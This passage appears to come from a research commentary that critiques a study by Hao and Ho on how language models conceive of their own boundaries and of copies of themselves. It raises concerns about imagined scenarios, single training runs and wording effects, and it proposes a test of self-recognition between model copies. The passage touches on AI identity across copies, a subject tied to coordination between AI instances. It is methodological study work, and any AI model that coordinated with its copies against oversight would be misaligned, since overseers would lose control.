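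All of these results come from models choosing among options in imagined situations, with one training run per version. According to Hao and Ho, *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) had earlier changed models' boundaries through instructions alone and found effects on behaviour, so a model's answer may depend heavily on the wording it has just read. Hao and Ho's question already stated that the other process was independent, and no model had to pick out its own messages from those of a copy. A shared log with the numbers removed would directly test whether a model can do this, and two copies running without random sampling should get exactly half of the answers right between them.
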